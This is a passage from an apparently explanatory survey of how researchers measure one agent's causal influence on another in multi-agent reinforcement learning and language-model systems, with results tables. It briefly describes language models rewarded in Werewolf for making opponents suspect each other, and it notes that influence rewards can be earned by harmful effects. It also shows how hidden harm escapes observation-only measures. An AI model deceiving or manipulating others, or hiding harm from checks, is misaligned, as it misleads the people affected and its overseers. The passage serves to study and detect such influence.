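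If A instead chooses between doing nothing and damaging the sealed box, B goes left either way. The score is ln 1 = 0 for both actions, though the damage leaves B worse off by 6.

If A removes half the contents while B watches, the score is also zero, because B's best option is still to fetch what is left. A high score can mean that B has found a way to limit the harm. Suppose B can take another job worth 7. It takes the job whenever it sees A remove half the contents, which cuts its loss from 5 to 3 but raises the score to 0.693 nats.

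### Rewarding agents for influence

Jaques and colleagues used this measure as a reward. An agent received αe + βc, where e is its ordinary reward, c is its influence on the others, and α and β are weights. They tested it in two games with five agents that earn 1 for each apple they collect. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents clean a river instead of harvesting. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly if the agents pick too many.

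| Training method | Group's reward in Cleanup | Group's reward in Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 89 | 485 |
| Earlier method that penalises unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated with a model of the other agents | 392 | 588 |

In one Cleanup run, the agent with the influence reward moved only when it was going for an apple, so its movements signaled to another agent that there were apples outside that agent's field of view.

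In a separate test, one agent could either eat apples that never ran out or open a box to free another agent. With the ordinary reward it never opened the box, but with the influence reward it opened it in 88 per cent of runs. The freed agent benefited, but *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the reward does not depend on whether the effect helps anyone. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could influence others in uncooperative ways.

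### Comparing B's next state and its payoff

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, proposed two other measures. With A as agent 1 and B as agent 2, the information measure is the average of

ln p(s₂′ | s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂) − ln p(s₂′ | s₂, a₂)

where s₂′ is B's next state. It shows how much A's state and action help to predict what happens to B, beyond what B's own state and action already show. It is zero if transition independence holds.

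The value of interaction replaces the logarithms with B's expected total reward. It is the average of

Q₂(s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂, s₂′) − Q₂*(s₂, a₂, s₂′)

where Q₂ takes account of A's actual state and action, and Q₂* averages over what they might have been. These totals include a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states, which fades during training.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler version that subtracts B's average expected payoff from its expected payoff given what A did. B's expected payoff is 10 if A does nothing and 4 if A damages the box. If A is equally likely to do either, the average is 7, so doing nothing scores +3 and damaging the box scores −3. These scores average to zero, so the last column below shows the gap between them instead.

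In each row, the parcel is on the left and A is equally likely to do nothing or take the action listed. A acts while B is waiting, and B then chooses a bay. In Wang and colleagues' model, each agent sees its whole state, so the model cannot represent a sealed box exactly. The table shows two ways to adapt it.

| A's alternative to doing nothing | B's actions (nats) | B's next state, if this is what B sees (nats) | B's next state, if this is its position and the parcel's contents (nats) | Gap in B's expected payoff |
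|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the lamp | 0.216 | 0.693 | 0 | 5 |
| Remove half the contents in plain sight | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 5 |
| Damage the contents of the sealed box | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 6 |
| Deliver a duplicate out of B's sight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Move the crate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No column matches any of the three forms exactly. The information measure detects hidden damage only if the modeller counts the contents as part of B's state, and even then it would give the same value, 0.693 nats, for scratching the contents as for ruining them. The payoff column includes every harm, but it gives the same figure for covering the lamp as for removing half the contents because it does not separate direct from mediated influence.

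In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the two measures differed in which interactions they encouraged. Two agents had to get through a maze in which a door stayed open only while one of them stood on a switch. Agents rewarded by either measure learned to hold the door open for each other. A second maze had three doors, and only one led to the room with the reward. After 7,400 rounds of training, the information measure still gave all three doors equal weight, while the value of interaction gave more weight to the useful one. The information measure worked better in tasks where every interaction was useful.

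### What newer methods reward

Both measures look mainly at the next step, and an effect may take longer to appear. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, give the example of an agent that steps aside so that a teammate can reach a better position a few moves later. Their method uses a learned model of the environment to predict what happens to the teammates after the agent's actual action and after several alternatives. Only that action differs at first, and then all the agents respond according to their policies. The effect c is the average difference between the teammates' predicted states, weighted over several future steps. The agent's extra reward is

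λ · κ · c

where λ is a fixed weight and κ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with how much better the team's latest step turned out than expected.

MAGIC outperformed leading earlier methods by an average of 26.9 per cent in one group of simulated tasks and 10.1 per cent in combat scenarios from the video game StarCraft. However, the final reward is unsuitable for detecting harm. Because κ reduces it when the team does badly, a low value can mean either that an agent had little effect or that it had a large and damaging one. Since κ describes the whole team's step, an agent can also receive credit for a good result that others produced.

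Recent work on language models often rewards changes in what others believe or do after a message. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) trained models to play a version of Among Us, in which crewmates try to identify an impostor. After each message, the program asked every crewmate whom they would vote for, and the speaker earned a reward if the others had become surer of the real impostor. The crewmates also learned to predict the impostor from the discussion, so that they would respond sensibly to good messages. These crewmates won about twice as often as those with standard training.

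*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) rewards a player when others' later votes or accusations move in the direction it intended. In the game Werewolf, a player on the wolves' side earns this reward by making players on the good side suspect each other. This score can count votes that the others would have cast anyway, unless it compares them with what would have happened without the player's message.

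Influence can also be mutual. In *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) reward agents for being influenced as well as for influencing. Each agent calculates the reward from its own actions and observations, so it doesn't need access to the other agent's policy.

### Signalling and listening

A message can carry information without affecting anyone. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where an agent's messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, from positive listening, where a message changes what the receiver does. If A calls out "left" whenever the parcel is on the left, A is signalling, but B is not listening in this sense if it can already see the lamp and would go left anyway.

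Lowe and colleagues found the same pattern in trained agents. In each round, two agents saw a new table of payoffs, exchanged symbols and then chose their actions. Lowe and colleagues measured signalling as the mutual information between an agent's message and its own action. The figures below are for games in which each agent had two actions.

| How the agents trained | Information between an agent's message and its own action |
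|---|---|
| Normally | 0.202 |
| With every message replaced by a random one before it arrived | 0.198 |
| Without any training of the message output | 0.171 |
| With separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 |

The agents signalled about as much when their messages could not reach the receiver, so usefulness cannot explain the signalling. Lowe and colleagues attribute it to the network's design. The same layers fed both the action output and the message output, and they learned to separate situations by which action to take. As a result, even an untrained message output tended to produce different symbols for different actions. The agents had little reason to listen to the messages, because they could predict each other's actions about as well from the payoff table.

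The researchers tested whether the receiver was listening by changing the message and measuring how much the receiver's action probabilities changed, much as Jaques and colleagues do. In 89 per cent of the games with two actions, changing the message had almost no effect.

Even when an agent listens to a message, the content may not be useful. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) studied language models that pass each other internal numerical representations instead of text. It compared the receiver's accuracy with no message, with a message about the problem at hand, and with a message of similar length that the sender had produced for a different problem. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH-500).

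| Model and test | Total effect of the message | Effect of a message about a different problem | Further effect of the right content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

The total in the top row is close to zero because two larger effects nearly cancel out. Receiving a message at all made the receiver worse, while the right content made it better. This benefit did not clearly depend on another agent, because the receiver did about as well with a message it had produced itself. Each test used only 40 to 100 problems, so some of the smaller figures are uncertain. Large changes in the receiver's predictions did not reliably lead to better answers.

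*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) separates a message's content from its source. It replays the same decision with the partner's real message, with that message attributed to the agent itself, with unrelated text and with no message.

### Why records of behaviour can mislead

Suppose a dispatcher radios A and B to go to the same bay, left or right with equal probability, and the log leaves out the call. A sets off first and B goes the same way. In the log, A's direction predicts B's perfectly, and the mutual information between them is 0.693 nats. But if an experimenter makes A go right after a call of "left", B still goes left, so A has no influence on B's direction.

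Many studies try to avoid such errors by accounting for B's past. Transfer entropy measures how much A's last action helps predict B's next action once B's last action is known. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) applies this idea to the meaning of what people say in conversation. It describes the result as predictive influence, which need not be causal.

Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested transfer entropy on pairs of learning agents from separate runs, which could not have affected each other. They used a standard check that shuffles one agent's record many times and detects influence if the real record predicts the other agent better than nearly all the shuffled ones. The check is designed to be wrong about 5 per cent of the time on such pairs.

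| Treatment of the records | False reports in a social dilemma | False reports in a coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.95% |
| Leave out the early part of training | 3.05% | 11.8% |
| Take account of the stage of training | 5.05% | 8.55% |
| Shuffle only within short periods | 5.25% | 5.50% |

The hidden common cause was the training schedule. Both agents tried actions at random early on and settled into a routine later, so one agent's behaviour indicated the stage of training and helped to predict the other's. Shuffling a whole record destroyed this pattern and made the real record look informative by comparison, while shuffling within short periods preserved the pattern. However, when four agents learned together in the social dilemma, all three remedies gave too many false reports, between 8 and 20 per cent.

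Common goals can have a similar effect, so *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) first removes the differences in level that a shared target produces, then looks for coordination. It also warns that small samples tend to inflate information measures.

B may also change its mind without A's influence. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) gives language models an estimate presented as their own, then shows them another participant's. In a control condition, it only asks them to reconsider, which shows how far their estimates drift by themselves.

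Records can also miss influence. Papadopoulos and Psannis note that an agent that always takes the same action has zero transfer entropy to and from every other agent. If A covers the lamp every day, the log contains no day with the lamp uncovered, so it cannot show what covering the lamp does.

Forcing A to act differently solves both problems, as long as B's circumstances stay the same. Jaques and colleagues could calculate the result because they had built the agents and stored everything B's choice depended on, including its internal memory. An outside observer rarely has this information.

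### Matching the intervention to the form

Changing A's action shows whether A influences B, but not through which route. Each form needs its own comparison:

| Form of influence | What to change | What to hold fixed | What to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | B's view of A or of what A has altered | The state when B chooses, and the payoff from each course of action | B's choices |
| Outcome-level | The part of the state or the payoff rule that A's action would alter | B's observations and course of action | B's payoff |
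| On the unobserved environment | A's action | B's course of action | The state, using a sensor that B lacks, and B's observations |

One way to measure influence is to block B's view, as with the masked runner. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) does something similar inside language models by preventing the receiver from attending to other agents' messages. In two models, blocking every such route removed the messages' effect completely. In a third, whose design also carries information in other ways, much of the effect remained. The block itself can also change behaviour. Blocking an equally long part of the receiver's own earlier answer instead increased the effect of the other agents' messages by 14 per cent in one model and 20 per cent in another. A fair test therefore needs a comparison that blocks something else.

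An experimenter could isolate outcome-level influence by secretly replacing the undamaged contents of B's box with damaged ones of the same weight. B would see the same lamp, make the same trip and earn 4 instead of 10. If B could feel a difference in weight, its observations would change too, and the test would no longer separate the effect on outcomes from the effect on observations.

Giving each agent its own copy of a shared resource shows whether influence passes through that resource. The private stores did this for the agents' notes. Abrahamsson and colleagues also ran a control with no store, but that changed the instructions and the available commands too. Separation alone does not identify the form of influence, because it can remove either form. For example, adding a second lamp that A cannot reach would remove a perceptual influence, and adding a second rowboat would remove an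 outcome-level one.

Tests that use only B's observations cannot detect any influence on the unobserved environment. B chooses its actions from its observations, so if A's action leaves those observations unchanged whatever B does, B's actions do not change either. Any score based only on what B sees and does is then the same with or without A's action, so collecting more of the same data does not help. Such a score cannot distinguish the damaged box, the duplicate and the crate, although they reduce B's reward by 6, 10 and 0. The value of interaction can detect the first two only because Wang and colleagues give the training program access to B's rewards.

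Finding such influence therefore requires information from outside B's view, such as its final account or an inspection. If A damages 30 per cent of boxes, an inspector who opens ten at random has a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one damaged. But the damage may have happened in the lorry. To test whether A caused it, the inspector could choose at random which boxes A can reach and compare the damage in those boxes with the damage in the rest.
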